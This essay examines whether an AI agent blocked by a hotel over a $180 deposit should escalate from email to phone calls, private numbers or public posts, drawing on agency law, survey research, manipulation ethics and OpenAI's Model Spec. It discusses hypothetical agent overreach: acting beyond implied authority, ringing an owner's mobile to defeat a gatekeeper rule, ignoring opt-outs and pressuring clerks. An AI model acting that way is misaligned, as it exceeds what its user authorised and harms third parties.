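# Should a Blocked AI Agent Switch to a More Persuasive Channel?

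## What it means for a blocked agent to change channel

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone over several steps, such as sending email, filling in forms or placing calls. The person or organisation it acts for is the user. Much of what users want done depends on a counterparty, an outside party whose reply or consent the agent needs, such as a hotel that has to give a refund, a clinic that has to offer a slot or a landlord who has to approve a repair. Channel escalation is when the agent fails to reach or persuade the counterparty and then switches to a means of contact that is harder to ignore or refuse, such as calling after an email.

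Consumer agents could make that move by late 2026. Google's Gemini telephones businesses for US users in all but five states (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Meta's Muse also calls businesses, for subscribers paying $20 a month or more, and a rival assistant, Grok Bot, can call private individuals who have consented (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*).

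### A $180 deposit

In one example, a traveller tells her agent to get back a $180 deposit from a hotel. The agent has sent two emails and has had no reply in six days. It has the front desk's number and has also found the owner's mobile number online. In the silence variant, nothing else happens. In the refusal variant, the hotel then answers "we do not refund this". In the stop variant, it answers "do not contact us again".

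The traveller never mentioned the telephone, so it is unclear whether her instruction covers a call. The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, handles such gaps with the concept of implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes this as the authority to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. For example, an employee told to send a document by overnight mail may pick the carrier if the employer hasn't named one. But if the employer set a limit of $100 and the employee spends $150, the employee has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the difference.

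When an agent telephones a hotel instead of emailing, some of the burden falls on the hotel. A call to the front desk takes up a clerk's time, and a call to the owner's mobile may interrupt his dinner. Choosing a carrier, by contrast, burdens only the principal, the legal term for the person in the user's position. Implied authority settles what the agent may do as far as the traveller is concerned, but not what the hotel has to put up with.

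Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has thought too little about third parties, whom agency law has always had to consider. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) supports their claim. In its corpus, 30 artifacts showed clear effects on third parties, but those people rarely got notice of what the agent was doing or a way to challenge it. The clerk who opens the traveller's email may not know that an AI system sent it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises this problem for recipients of agents' messages in general.

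### Five kinds of block

A block is whatever stops the agent's progress. Blocks can look much alike to the agent, since in every case the task is still open and the $180 has not arrived. But they differ in how much they reveal about the counterparty, and the sensible next step varies with the block.

An agent learns least about why it is blocked when it gets no reply. If a hotel hasn't answered two emails, they may be in a spam folder, the manager may be away, the clerk may be waiting for the accounts office, or somebody may have read both and hoped the sender would give up. A third email does little to separate these possibilities, because whatever kept the first two from being answered will probably affect it too. A call to the front desk fails for different reasons than an email does, so it can test whether the request ever reached a person. This argument for calling weakens once a clerk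 has taken a message and nobody calls back. The hotel is then unlikely to have simply missed the request, and the silence begins to look like an unstated refusal.

If the hotel replies "we do not refund this", the agent knows that its request was received. The answer might still properly change if the agent raises a reason the hotel has not considered, such as a clause in the booking terms, or if someone with more discretion than the clerk makes the decision. The agent can pursue either by email. If it phones to repeat the same request, it changes only the channel. However, the reply may be a stock sentence that someone pasted in without looking at the booking, in which case a call might get the request properly considered for the first time. The agent usually cannot tell from the text whether anyone looked at the booking.

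A request to stop, or opt-out, is about contact. The hotel may tell the traveller's agent "Do not contact us again" and still owe her $180. The term in US telephone law for such a request is "revocation of consent". The agent should stop writing and look for remedies that don't depend on the hotel's willingness to talk, perhaps a dispute through the card issuer or a small claims court. The traveller should decide whether to pursue them.

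A rule or gatekeeper can stop the agent before anyone has considered the request. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has announced a policy that restricts AI agents' access to its platform, as Steele (2026) noted in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*. Everyday examples include receptionists, telephone menus and notices that refunds go through the web form. What the agent should do depends on whom the rule excludes. If everyone must use the form, the agent can use it too. If the rule excludes AI agents, the traveller may still get through, so the agent can pass the step to her. In both cases, ringing the owner's mobile to get past the front desk would defeat the rule.

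When an email bounces or a phone number is dead, the channel is broken and nobody has decided anything. Changing channel then only replaces what failed. The closest working substitute is enough, such as a second address or the contact form on the hotel's website, and the failure is no reason to try the owner's mobile.

It can be hard to tell a refusal from a technical failure. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that when Meta tested Muse's calls, businesses began hanging up once they realised they were talking to an AI. In a call log, a hang-up may look the same as a lost connection, which would be a good reason to call again. These hang-ups were refusals, but the businesses were refusing the caller and may have had no objection to the booking. Meta then experimented with human contractors to fill the gaps, but the plan fell through because of privacy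 concerns and problems with some call-centre operators.

### What changes with the channel

The channels open to an agent differ in at least five ways that matter to the person being contacted. In the comparison below, a "private number" is a person's own line, such as the owner's mobile, and not the business's line. An agent can call or text it.

| Channel | Does it interrupt? | Does it demand an answer at once? | Does it carry a voice? | Who else sees or hears it? | What record does it leave? |
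|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Hardly; it waits in an inbox | No | No | Colleagues who share the mailbox | The full text, on both sides |
| Text message | Somewhat, through an alert | No, though a quick reply is customary | No | Usually nobody | The full text, on both phones |
| Phone call to the business | Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff and customers within earshot | Number, time and length; the words only if someone records or transcribes them |
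| Private number | Yes, including off duty | Yes for a call, less so for a text | Only for a call | Family or friends nearby | A log or text on a personal device, outside the business's files |
| Public post | Only if the business gets an alert | No, but the delay is visible | Not usually | Anyone | A public text that others can copy and search |

An agent can change channel without escalating. Switching from email to a web form makes its request no more persuasive, and switching from a call to an email makes it less persuasive.

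An escalation can make a request harder to ignore, harder to refuse, or both. Interruption makes it harder to ignore. A ringing phone gets attention that an inbox does not, and attention is all the traveller's emails lack if they are in a spam folder. The demand for an immediate answer, the voice and the audience mainly make the request harder to refuse. A clerk who receives an email can look up the policy, ask a colleague and decline in one typed line. On the phone, the same clerk has to say no to a speaking voice within seconds, perhaps with guests waiting at the desk. A public post about the deposit lets the hotel take its time, but future guests can see that it hasn't paid, so refusing can hurt its reputation even if the deposit was never refundable.

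Pressure is influence that works by making refusal awkward, damaging or tiring rather than by giving a reason. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though accounts differ on where it begins. Ringing the front desk five times in an afternoon is pressure. Telling the clerk that the owner has approved the refund, when he has not, is manipulation on almost any account. One polite call to ask whether the emails arrived involves no manipulation and little pressure, so knowing that the agent switched to the telephone is not enough to tell whether it behaved badly.

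These properties come together, so the agent can't choose only the one it needs. If the hotel hasn't answered its emails, interrupting someone may help, but a telephone call also brings a voice and the expectation of an immediate answer. The agent can partly offset this by asking only whether the emails arrived, offering to send them again, and letting the hotel decide in its own time. If the hotel has already refused, the agent doesn't need to get its attention, and calling with the same request mainly makes it harder for the hotel to say no again.

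An email leaves both sides with the same text. After a call, the clerk may have only a memory of what was agreed, while Gemini gives its user a live transcript, as TechSpot reported. This could put the hotel at a disadvantage if the traveller later disputes what the clerk promised.

### Handing over and reporting back

In customer service, "escalation" usually means passing a case from a chatbot or a junior clerk to a human with more authority. This changes who acts, but not necessarily the channel. The traveller could write the third email herself, or take over a call her agent had begun. She might press the clerk harder than any software would, but she would hear how the clerk was taking it and would have to answer for what she said.

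An agent that reports back leaves the counterparty alone. It tells the user what it tried, what happened and which options remain, and then waits. It can do this after any of the five blocks, so it always has an alternative to pressing the counterparty.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes a duty of this kind. An agent must keep within a scope it shares with the user, which sets the sub-goals it may pursue and the side effects, such as sending emails, that the user will accept. If the agent cannot complete the task within that scope, or if a broader one would substantially improve the result, it should notify the user and seek approval. It may not go ahead merely because the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its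 Model Spec* and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice.

Reporting back has drawbacks. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial steps, since people who get many such requests may start approving them automatically. A traveller who delegated the deposit claim so she could forget about it won't want an update every other day, and if she is slow to answer, the delay weakens her claim. With $180 at stake and six days of silence, one short message would probably be enough, telling her that two emails have gone unanswered and asking whether the agent should ring the front desk.

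### Three views

Few people would object if the agent replaced a dead email address with a working one. Disagreement begins when it calls the front desk and grows when it calls the owner's mobile. The case for trying another channel is that the traveller has asked for help with a reasonable request, silence is seldom an answer, and a competent human assistant would have called the hotel by now. The case against adding pressure is that anything a call gains that emails could not is likely to come from the clerk's discomfort at refusing, which is no reason to pay anyone $180. A third view is that the agent may change channel if the traveller permits it and the agent follows the same-rules principle, which holds that its duties on honesty, disclosure and respect for refusals are the same on every channel.

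## The case for trying another channel

People who favour persistence hold an AI agent to the standard of a competent human assistant. The traveller asked the agent to get her refund, and email was only the first way of pursuing it. An agent that gives up when its first email goes unanswered leaves her with the tedious work she wanted to hand off.

### Diligence and the published number

Lawyers have written this duty down. Under a comment on Massachusetts's diligence rule, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.3*, lawyers should pursue a client's matter despite opposition, obstruction or personal inconvenience. The D.C. Bar, commenting on its equivalent rule, says procrastination may be the professional failing clients resent most widely. By the Massachusetts standard, an unanswered email is a small obstruction, and phoning the hotel is a modest response.

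Both sets of comments also limit the duty. A lawyer need not press for every advantage and has some discretion over means. Zeal does not require offensive tactics, and the lawyer must still treat everyone involved with consideration and avoid needless harm. The comparison with an AI agent is loose, since no bar association can discipline software, and a lawyer's opponent often has a lawyer too, while the hotel clerk has no advocate and must also serve other guests. Even so, anyone who applies the professional duty of diligence to an AI agent should also apply its limits.

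The hotel invites calls by printing the front-desk number on its website, and a guest asking about a deposit is the sort of caller it expects. The makers of calling agents also distinguish between businesses and private individuals. Grok Bot, which needs consent to call private individuals, calls businesses to negotiate bills, as PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes. Google is exploring calls to individuals for Gemini, according to Keverenge.

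This invitation has limits. The agent can also find the owner's mobile number online, but he may have put it there for suppliers rather than guests. A hotel that wants its guests to ring may also not want calls from their software. The businesses that hung up on Muse evidently didn't. Some builders of these tools answer that companies automated their own side first. In *Companies use AI to take your calls*, michaelphi announced a calling agent named Piper and complained of a "weird asymmetry" in which companies use AI to talk to customers who still dial by hand. That is a fair point about a retail chain with a voice bot, but it applies less to a small hotel where a person picks up.

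### Companies that make claims hard on purpose

Diligence matters more when the counterparty is being difficult on purpose. Behavioural scientists call such obstacles "sludge". Morningstar, introducing Cass Sunstein's book *Sludge*, describes it as friction or complexity that discourages people from doing what may be in their own interest.

The marketing researchers Yi Zhu and Anthony Dukes explained why trying another channel can help. In many customer-service operations, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of their work, the first person a customer reaches has little power to help. Reaching a manager takes more time and frustration, which the researchers call a hassle cost. Customers with small claims give up, and the company pays less. Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* reports that the researchers acknowledge one benefit of the hassle, which is that it also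 deters people with illegitimate claims. According to the newspaper, the average American spends 13 hours a year on hold with customer service.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Toyota's motor-finance arm to pay $60 million over alleged practices that included thwarting refunds and deliberately setting up a dead-end hotline for cancellations, according to an article excerpted in Longreads' *That Dropped Call With Customer Service* (2025). The bureau, by then much diminished, cancelled the order in May 2025.

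Sludge works on people because they value their time, and an agent has no free time to lose. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, a working mother of twins in San Francisco, says she used to skip returns to online sellers because they were annoying. Once she gave them to an agent, she got $250 back. The agent also booked an appointment with her electric company, which saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. Her account doesn't suggest that anyone was resisting her, so it supports handing chores to an agent more than having the agent press harder.

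The sludge argument has other weak points. Toyota's alleged dead end was a telephone line, so a customer who switches to the phone may meet the obstruction there. An agent also removes the hassle for people with bad claims, who will then pursue them as tirelessly as the traveller pursues her good one. And deliberate obstruction may be rarer than complaints suggest. Researchers at Maynooth University took out 67 subscriptions to leading news sites and then cancelled them, expecting to spend a lot of time on the phone, but they had to call for only four. News sites differ from hotels, but the result is a reason not to assume that every slow business is obstructing its customers on purpose.

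PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. Where such a rule applies, a customer who insists on reaching a human is asking for what the law provides.

### Users who cannot easily call

Some people cannot make the call themselves, or find it difficult, for example because they are deaf, have a stammer, speak the language poorly or work while the hotel's manager is in. If the hotel settles disputes only by telephone, an agent that is only allowed to write leaves them worse off than guests who can easily call.

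*Hidden Deals*, by the British charity Citizens Advice, looks at how people with mental health problems fare in a telecoms market where customers have to haggle. In the charity's earlier research on mobile and broadband, only one person in three said they always shopped around for the best deal. Among the others, 31% found it too time-consuming, 26% too stressful and 17% too difficult. One customer described telling companies about their mental health and asking staff to be patient. An agent could spare that person the conversation, although it might have to disclose the same private facts before staff would be patient with it.

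In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether a customer's use of Muse to call a service might count as a "reasonable adjustment", a change that British equality law requires a service to make so that disabled people can use it. He is uneasy about his own suggestion because he expects agents to greatly increase demand on phone lines, and he worries that people "trying it on" will use the Equality Act 2010 as a weapon.

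The access argument justifies having the agent make the call that the user would have made if she could use a phone, because that gives her the same access as guests who can. It doesn't justify calling ten times, since those guests wouldn't do that.

### What two unanswered emails reveal

Calling the hotel is easier to defend if its silence leaves the matter undecided, because an agent that calls when silence usually means no is contesting a decision.

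Suppose, for illustration, that before the agent writes there is a 0.3 chance that nobody reads the inbox, a 0.4 chance that the reader is slow and replies to half of all messages, and a 0.3 chance that the reader has decided not to answer. Two emails are certain to go unanswered in the first and last cases, and have a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of going unanswered with a slow reader. Multiplying each starting chance by the chance of two silences gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.7, gives updated chances of about 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43. The same steps work for any number of emails.

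| Unanswered emails | Inbox unread | Slow reader | Decided not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.50 | under 0.01 | 0.50 |

After two unanswered emails, the agent can be fairly sure that the recipient isn't just a slow reader. Sending more emails that go unanswered won't help it tell whether the inbox is unread or the recipient has decided not to answer, since both remain equally likely. A third email has only a 7% chance of getting a reply (0.14 × 0.5).

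A phone call can distinguish those two cases. Even if the clerk only takes a message, the same method shows how much the agent learns. Suppose the probability that the hotel calls back is 0.7 if it missed the emails, 0.5 if it is slow to reply, and 0 if it has decided not to answer. If nobody calls back, the probability that the hotel has decided not to answer rises from 0.43 to 0.68.

If the clerk refuses over the phone, the agent should stop asking, because it called only to find out whether the hotel had missed its emails or ignored them. A second call with the same request could succeed only by wearing the clerk down.

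The result depends on the starting probabilities, which is a problem for anyone who relies on sludge to justify a call. Innocent silence and tactical silence are both reasons to call, but they can't both explain the same hotel's behaviour. If the hotel tends to stonewall, the probabilities might start at 0.1 for an unread inbox, 0.3 for a slow reader and 0.6 for a decision not to answer. Two silences then raise the last figure to 0.77. The silence is then probably a refusal, so the case for calling has to rest on the traveller's right to the money instead of on doubt about whether anyone saw her request.

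### What happens when surveys change channel

Survey researchers have data on unexplained silence, because most people who ignore a questionnaire never say why. Don Dillman's Tailored Design Method, a well-known guide to running surveys, stresses varying how researchers approach people, and many surveys now follow an unanswered letter or web link with a phone call. In patient surveys, telephoning after a mailing typically raises the response rate by about 13 percentage points over either method alone.

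The largest recent test is a randomised trial with 36,001 patients from 46 American hospitals, reported in *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* (Elliott, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Contacting patients by web, then post, then phone produced the highest response and the most representative sample. In preliminary results from HCAHPS, the national hospital survey for which researchers ran the trial, phone alone did no better than post alone, with each reaching 23%. The benefit came from combining channels, as one would expect if different people miss different kinds of message, though part of it may have come simply from asking more times. Phone worked better as the second channel among younger and more diverse groups of patients, and post among older, less diverse ones.

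Another trial lets us estimate how many people who didn't respond through one channel would have responded through another. In *Comparing SF-36 Scores Collected Through Web-Based Questionnaire Self-completions and Telephone Interviews*, 245 of 840 patients answered a health questionnaire online, even with reminders, while 630 of 840 in a separate group answered by telephone. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 385 of the 595 patients who didn't answer online, or 65%, would have answered by telephone. That gap is unusually wide. The article cites a review of nine comparisons in which the median response rate was 23% online and 40% by telephone, and the same calculation on those medians gives a minimum of only about 22%.

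Fowler, Gallagher and Stringfellow (2002) telephoned health plan members who had not returned a mailed survey and compared them with those who had. On 17 of 19 measures of health and need for care, the people who had returned the survey were worse off. Many of those who had not returned it seem to have had less reason to care about the subject. A hotel clerk may likewise leave the traveller's email unanswered because $180 matters much less to him than to her.

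Changing channels doesn't reach everyone. *Deployment of a mixed-mode data collection strategy* describes a health survey that used two mailings and then phone calls to people who hadn't replied. Just over half of the 6,716 people sampled eventually took part, and the calls did little to bring in several groups the mailings had missed, such as younger and nonwhite people.

Applying these results to the hotel raises another difficulty. *Current Knowledge and Considerations Regarding Survey Refusals* (Dutwin, Loft and colleagues, 2014), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, notes that a telephone survey puts people "on the spot" in a way that post and web surveys do not. Some of those who answered by phone may have agreed because it was awkward to decline, the effect studied in the compliance experiments. The surveys therefore show that people who had not replied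 often say yes when someone calls, but not how many were willing from the start. This matters less if the agent asks only whether the emails arrived.

Writing again also puts some pressure on the recipient. Dutwin and colleagues mention a 1978 hypothesis that repeated mailings work partly by making people feel guilty, or by convincing them that replying is easier than continuing to ignore the letters. Several polite follow-up emails may therefore put more pressure on the hotel than one short call.

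### Approaching people who have said no

Survey organisations also go back to people who have refused, a practice they call refusal conversion. Dutwin and colleagues put the usual success rate in landline surveys at about 10% to 30%. Voorpostel's *Refusal conversion* (2019) reports higher rates in the Swiss Household Panel, which has followed thousands of households since 1999. Interviewers re-approached 927 households in 2015, and 353 of them (38%) completed the household questionnaire. Between 2005 and 2015, the yearly rate ranged from 19% to 61%.

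Much of what the field counts as refusal is ambiguous, so these numbers don't prove that a no is seldom final. Dutwin and colleagues cite research in which over half of initial telephone refusals came from people who said only "hello" before hanging up. Survey organisations sort refusals into "soft" ones, such as being too busy, and "hard" ones, such as a demand never to call again, and both guides tell researchers to leave the hard ones alone. Dutwin and colleagues go further and do not support trying to convert anyone who understood the request and clearly declined. The Swiss panel as a rule no longer contacts households that refuse in writing or through its hotline. It approaches about 80% of refusing households again, so the success rates exclude many of the firmest refusals.

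If the hotel's clerk says the manager is away until Monday, that is a soft refusal, and the agent may call on Monday. "Do not contact us again" is a hard refusal. "We do not refund this" is closer to hard than soft, provided somebody had read the request. The comparison with surveys is imperfect because the hotel may well owe the traveller her deposit, whereas nobody is obliged to answer a survey. She can still try to recover the deposit through a card dispute or small claims court.

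Timing matters with soft refusals. Dutwin and colleagues describe an analysis of nine American surveys in which second approaches were least successful in the first six days after a refusal and more successful from the seventh day to the eighteenth. On this evidence, an agent would do better to wait a week, even though it could call back within a minute.

### Where a tireless agent should stop

Critics of the diligence argument say that it gives an agent no point at which to stop. People eventually give up on their own because calling takes time they value. If the traveller values her time at $20 an hour and a call takes 15 minutes, each call costs her $5. With $180 at stake, she should give up once the next call has less than about a 3% chance of success. If an agent's call costs ten cents, it should keep calling until the chance drops below about one in 1,800. The lawyers' rule is to carry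 on despite personal inconvenience, but its drafters wrote it for people, and inconvenience already limits how long people persist.

Defenders reply that the traveller has interests beyond the $180, and that a good assistant would weigh them without being told to. She may want to stay at the hotel again, and she probably doesn't want its staff to remember her as the guest whose software kept calling all afternoon. She may also have to answer for the calls, since users of Grok Bot are legally responsible for the ones it makes, as PYMNTS notes.

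This is a good answer for most users, but it fails for a user who will never return to the hotel, doesn't care what its staff think and has little to fear from the law. That user's agent has only courtesy as a reason to stop, and it owes the clerk courtesy whatever its user wants. The D.C. Bar's comment treats consideration for others as an obligation separate from zeal, and the case for persistence needs to include that obligation too.

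With that addition, the agent may persist by calling the front desk once after two unanswered emails, and again only if the clerk's answer leaves something open. Survey researchers have had to set a similar limit for interviewers whose job is to persist. Dutwin and colleagues advise against trying more than once to persuade the same person to take part after a refusal, although some organisations seem to do so. They knew of no evidence on how well repeated attempts work and based their advice on the rights of the people being called.

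## The case against adding pressure

Suppose the hotel has answered the traveller's emails with "we do not refund this", and her agent is about to ring the front desk with the same request. People who oppose channel escalation ask why a call should work when the email did not. Their argument has five steps:

1. The agent is changing channel because its message did not move the hotel.
2. It has no new reason to offer.
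3. If the call succeeds anyway, pressure made the difference.
4. Winning agreement by pressure fails to respect the other person's judgement.
5. The agent therefore should not call.

The argument against this particular call is hard to fault if somebody at the hotel actually considered the request, but it is much weaker as an argument against calling in general.

### Reach, understanding and pressure

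If a hotel has not replied to an agent's email, the email may have gone to spam unread rather than failed to persuade anyone. A call that leads someone to open it gets the request to the clerk, who can then judge it as she would have if the email had arrived properly.

A clerk who did read the email may have misunderstood it. Perhaps she thought it was a request to cancel a future stay, or couldn't find the booking because the traveller made it under another surname. On the phone she can ask questions, and the agent can clear up in half a minute what might otherwise take four emails. The agent offers no new reason, but the clerk now understands the original one. We can conclude that a successful call worked through pressure only if the hotel had already seen and understood the request.

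The results alone don't show which of these happened. Suppose agents call 100 hotels that have not paid a refund after two emails, and 30 then pay. Of those, 12 had never seen the emails, 8 had misunderstood them, and 10 gave in because the clerk did not like to refuse out loud. The case against pressure applies only to those 10. But the agents' logs would show 30 refunds with nothing to distinguish them, so a developer who trained an agent on refunds obtained would be rewarding pressure as well as the calls that cleared up missed or misunderstood emails.

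A developer could separate the effects with an experiment. The agent would send registered letters to some hotels to measure how many pay once somebody reads the request. It would call a second group, answer their questions and ask for the decision by email, to measure how many more pay once they understand the request. It would call a third group and ask for a decision on the spot. If the third group pays still more refunds, most of the further increase probably comes from pressure, though some may come from clerks who would have agreed but forgotten to send the email.

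### Would an announced call be manipulation?

The argument that pressure is disrespectful relies on philosophical work about manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. A call in which the agent immediately says it is an AI system calling for a guest who wants her $180 deposit back would count as manipulation under some of these accounts but not others.

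Manipulation is easier to identify if it is defined as hidden influence rather than as bypassing reason. Taken literally, bypassing reason means something like hypnosis or subliminal advertising, and a phone call about a deposit is nothing like either. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think its deeper harm is to the victim's autonomy rather than their finances.

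An announced call passes this test, since the clerk knows who is calling and why. Some details of the call might not. The agent could call at three in the afternoon because clerks give way when guests are queuing to check in, or use a voice that testing had shown to be hard to refuse. The clerk would hear the voice without knowing why the agent had it. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, opens with a much worse case, in which journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless".

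Other philosophers ask whether the influencer hides an intention. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. An agent would fail that test if it said it was only checking that the emails had arrived and then tried to get the clerk to commit to a refund.

Manipulation can't consist only of hidden influence, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The teenager hides nothing, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative. If secrecy were the only test, an agent could call the hotel ten times a day without being manipulative, as long as it identified itself each time.

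According to trickery accounts, manipulating someone means getting them to adopt a false belief, or an emotion or focus of attention that doesn't fit the situation. A truthful call is not trickery, but it becomes trickery if the agent falsely says the traveller is stranded without money, or makes the clerk feel guiltier than $180 warrants. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account and argues that it fails. One difficulty is again nagging, which can be manipulative without deceiving anyone.

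Only the pressure accounts could count an honest, announced call as manipulation. In a 1986 discussion of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor has not convinced him, and he could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. A clerk who pays because she does not want to turn down a caller in front of guests is in much the same position.

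This account may cover too much, because almost any request made in person is a little awkward to refuse. Joel Rudinow narrowed it by counting pressure as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness they believe will leave the target unable to resist. By this test, calling the clerk might be manipulative during the check-in rush but would not be at a random hour. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver asked whether the influencer's main purpose was still to convince someone in good faith or had become to engineer their assent. By that standard, an agent may call to explain a request that the clerk has misread, but not to repeat one that she has understood and refused.

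Klenk's 2022 account of manipulation fits AI agents especially well. He describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. An agent that calls a clerk because calls win more refunds, without caring why, would be manipulating the clerk even if everything it said were true. The same call would be acceptable if the agent made it because the clerk seemed to have misunderstood the booking.

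This also helps with the question of whether software can have manipulative intentions. The encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones change users' behaviour most. It could settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person used them, although nobody chose them for that reason. Some philosophers say such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Another possibility is to blame designers who took too little care to prevent this. Either way, a developer who rewards an agent for getting refunds without checking how it got them has made pressure more likely.

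### Is pressure always wrong?

If the deposit is refundable under the hotel's own terms, the hotel owes the traveller $180, and creditors routinely put pressure on debtors. A card dispute also makes refusal costly, and few people would call it disrespectful. But in a card dispute, someone outside the quarrel reviews the reasons, and the pressure falls on the business. When an agent phones, the pressure falls on whoever answers, who probably didn't write the refund policy and may not have the power to change it.

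A hotel that buries its refund process may have manipulated the traveller before her agent called anyone. In a 2025 book, Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation and applies it to sludge as well as to social pressure. Patricia Greenspan has noted that people often recommend manipulation to those who cannot act openly to get what they want. That is a reason to judge a frustrated guest gently, but it is less of an excuse for an agent that could send the hotel's terms to the card issuer.

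On a common view, manipulation is wrong "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Most philosophers do not think it is wrong whatever the consequences. An agent that accepted the pro tanto view would choose the route that applied less pressure whenever two routes would work, and would want a serious reason for any pressure that remained. A $180 deposit is a weak reason. But if a pharmacy had not confirmed an insulin delivery that a patient needed that night, the agent could call repeatedly, and the pharmacist's discomfort would matter very little.

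Opponents of pressure can argue that it is disrespectful even if the clerk is free to say no and hang up. The philosopher Sarah Buss has questioned whether manipulation takes away anyone's autonomy, since the target usually still makes the choice, but the charge of disrespect doesn't depend on the answer. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers" and not as justifications. An agent that tried email, then a text, then the front desk, then the owner's mobile until something worked would be treating channels the same way.

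Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right, so the question becomes what the clerk and the hotel have a right to. The hotel publishes its number, so one call about a booking seems to infringe no right, but that is harder to say of a call made after the hotel has asked the agent to stop.

Once someone has asked not to be contacted again, even a good new reason does not justify another message. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome, and it calls this an excess of influence, though not manipulation. The five-step argument does not cover this case because it applies only when the agent has nothing new to say. An agent that finds a helpful clause in the booking terms after being told "do not contact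 us again" should give it to the traveller, who can use it in a card dispute.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 turns some of these ideas into instructions. In it, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. In one political example, the model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but may offer to draft a persuasive letter that does not target him personally. A refund script that played on a clerk's fear of her manager would be objectionable for the same reason.

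The document also protects non-users. An agent should keep each action in proportion to its objective and prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users alike. This favours an email over a call and the front desk over the owner's mobile, but the agent has to work that out for itself because the passage does not rank channels. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending emails but not telephone calls. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that agents should fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The choice of channel is often one of those details.

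OpenAI comes closest to a rule about channels in its guidance on privacy. The model may give out a public official's office number but not a personal number, even one that is available online. In one example, a user asks for the Toronto mayor's mobile number, and the model declines and offers to help through official channels. Another example treats it as wrong to find a company's staff by guessing email addresses and sending messages until some do not bounce. Both examples concern what a model gives its user, but it would be odd if an agent could call a private number that it was not allowed to disclose.

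It is unclear how far an opt-out would protect the hotel under these rules. To guard against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, OpenAI gives no authority by default to content that an agent reads through its tools. The agent would therefore treat "Do not contact us again" from the hotel as information, while "keep trying" from the traveller would carry a user's authority. The hotel still has some protection because users cannot override OpenAI's rule on disrupting non-users, but how much depends on how the model weighs the disruption.

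OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, then replaced it in October 2026. The updates mainly concerned teenagers and false premises in users' questions, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the principles for agents.

### Ten cents for the caller, six minutes for the clerk

An agent's call takes little of the user's money or time. Meta, for example, charges Muse subscribers a flat fee, and the agent keeps working after the user closes the app, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. One more call therefore adds nothing to the user's bill and takes none of their time.

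A hotel clerk still has to answer an agent's call. If 60 guests a month have an unsettled request, an agent calls once about each, each call takes six minutes, and a clerk costs $20 an hour, the calls cost the hotel $120 a month.

| Who calls | Calls a month | Staff time | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guest in five, in person, once | 12 | 1 hour 12 minutes | $24 |
| Every guest's agent, once | 60 | 6 hours | $120 |
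| Every guest's agent, ten times | 600 | 60 hours | $1,200 |

Sixty hours is more than a third of a full-time clerk's month. If each call costs the callers' side ten cents, all 600 cost it $60, a twentieth of what they cost the hotel. An agent that counted only its own ten cents would keep calling about a $180 refund until the chance of success fell below one in 1,800. If it also counted the clerk's $2, it would stop at about one in 86. Even that threshold favours the caller, because the refund only moves $180 from the hotel to the traveller, while the clerk's six minutes are lost.

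The wait for other callers grows faster than the number of calls. In the simplest queueing model, where calls arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is the average call length multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time the line is busy. If calls average six minutes, one clerk can take at most ten an hour. The average wait is 6 minutes at five calls an hour, 24 minutes at eight, and 54 minutes at nine. Real callers would hang up before then, but some of them would be guests with a more urgent problem than an old deposit.

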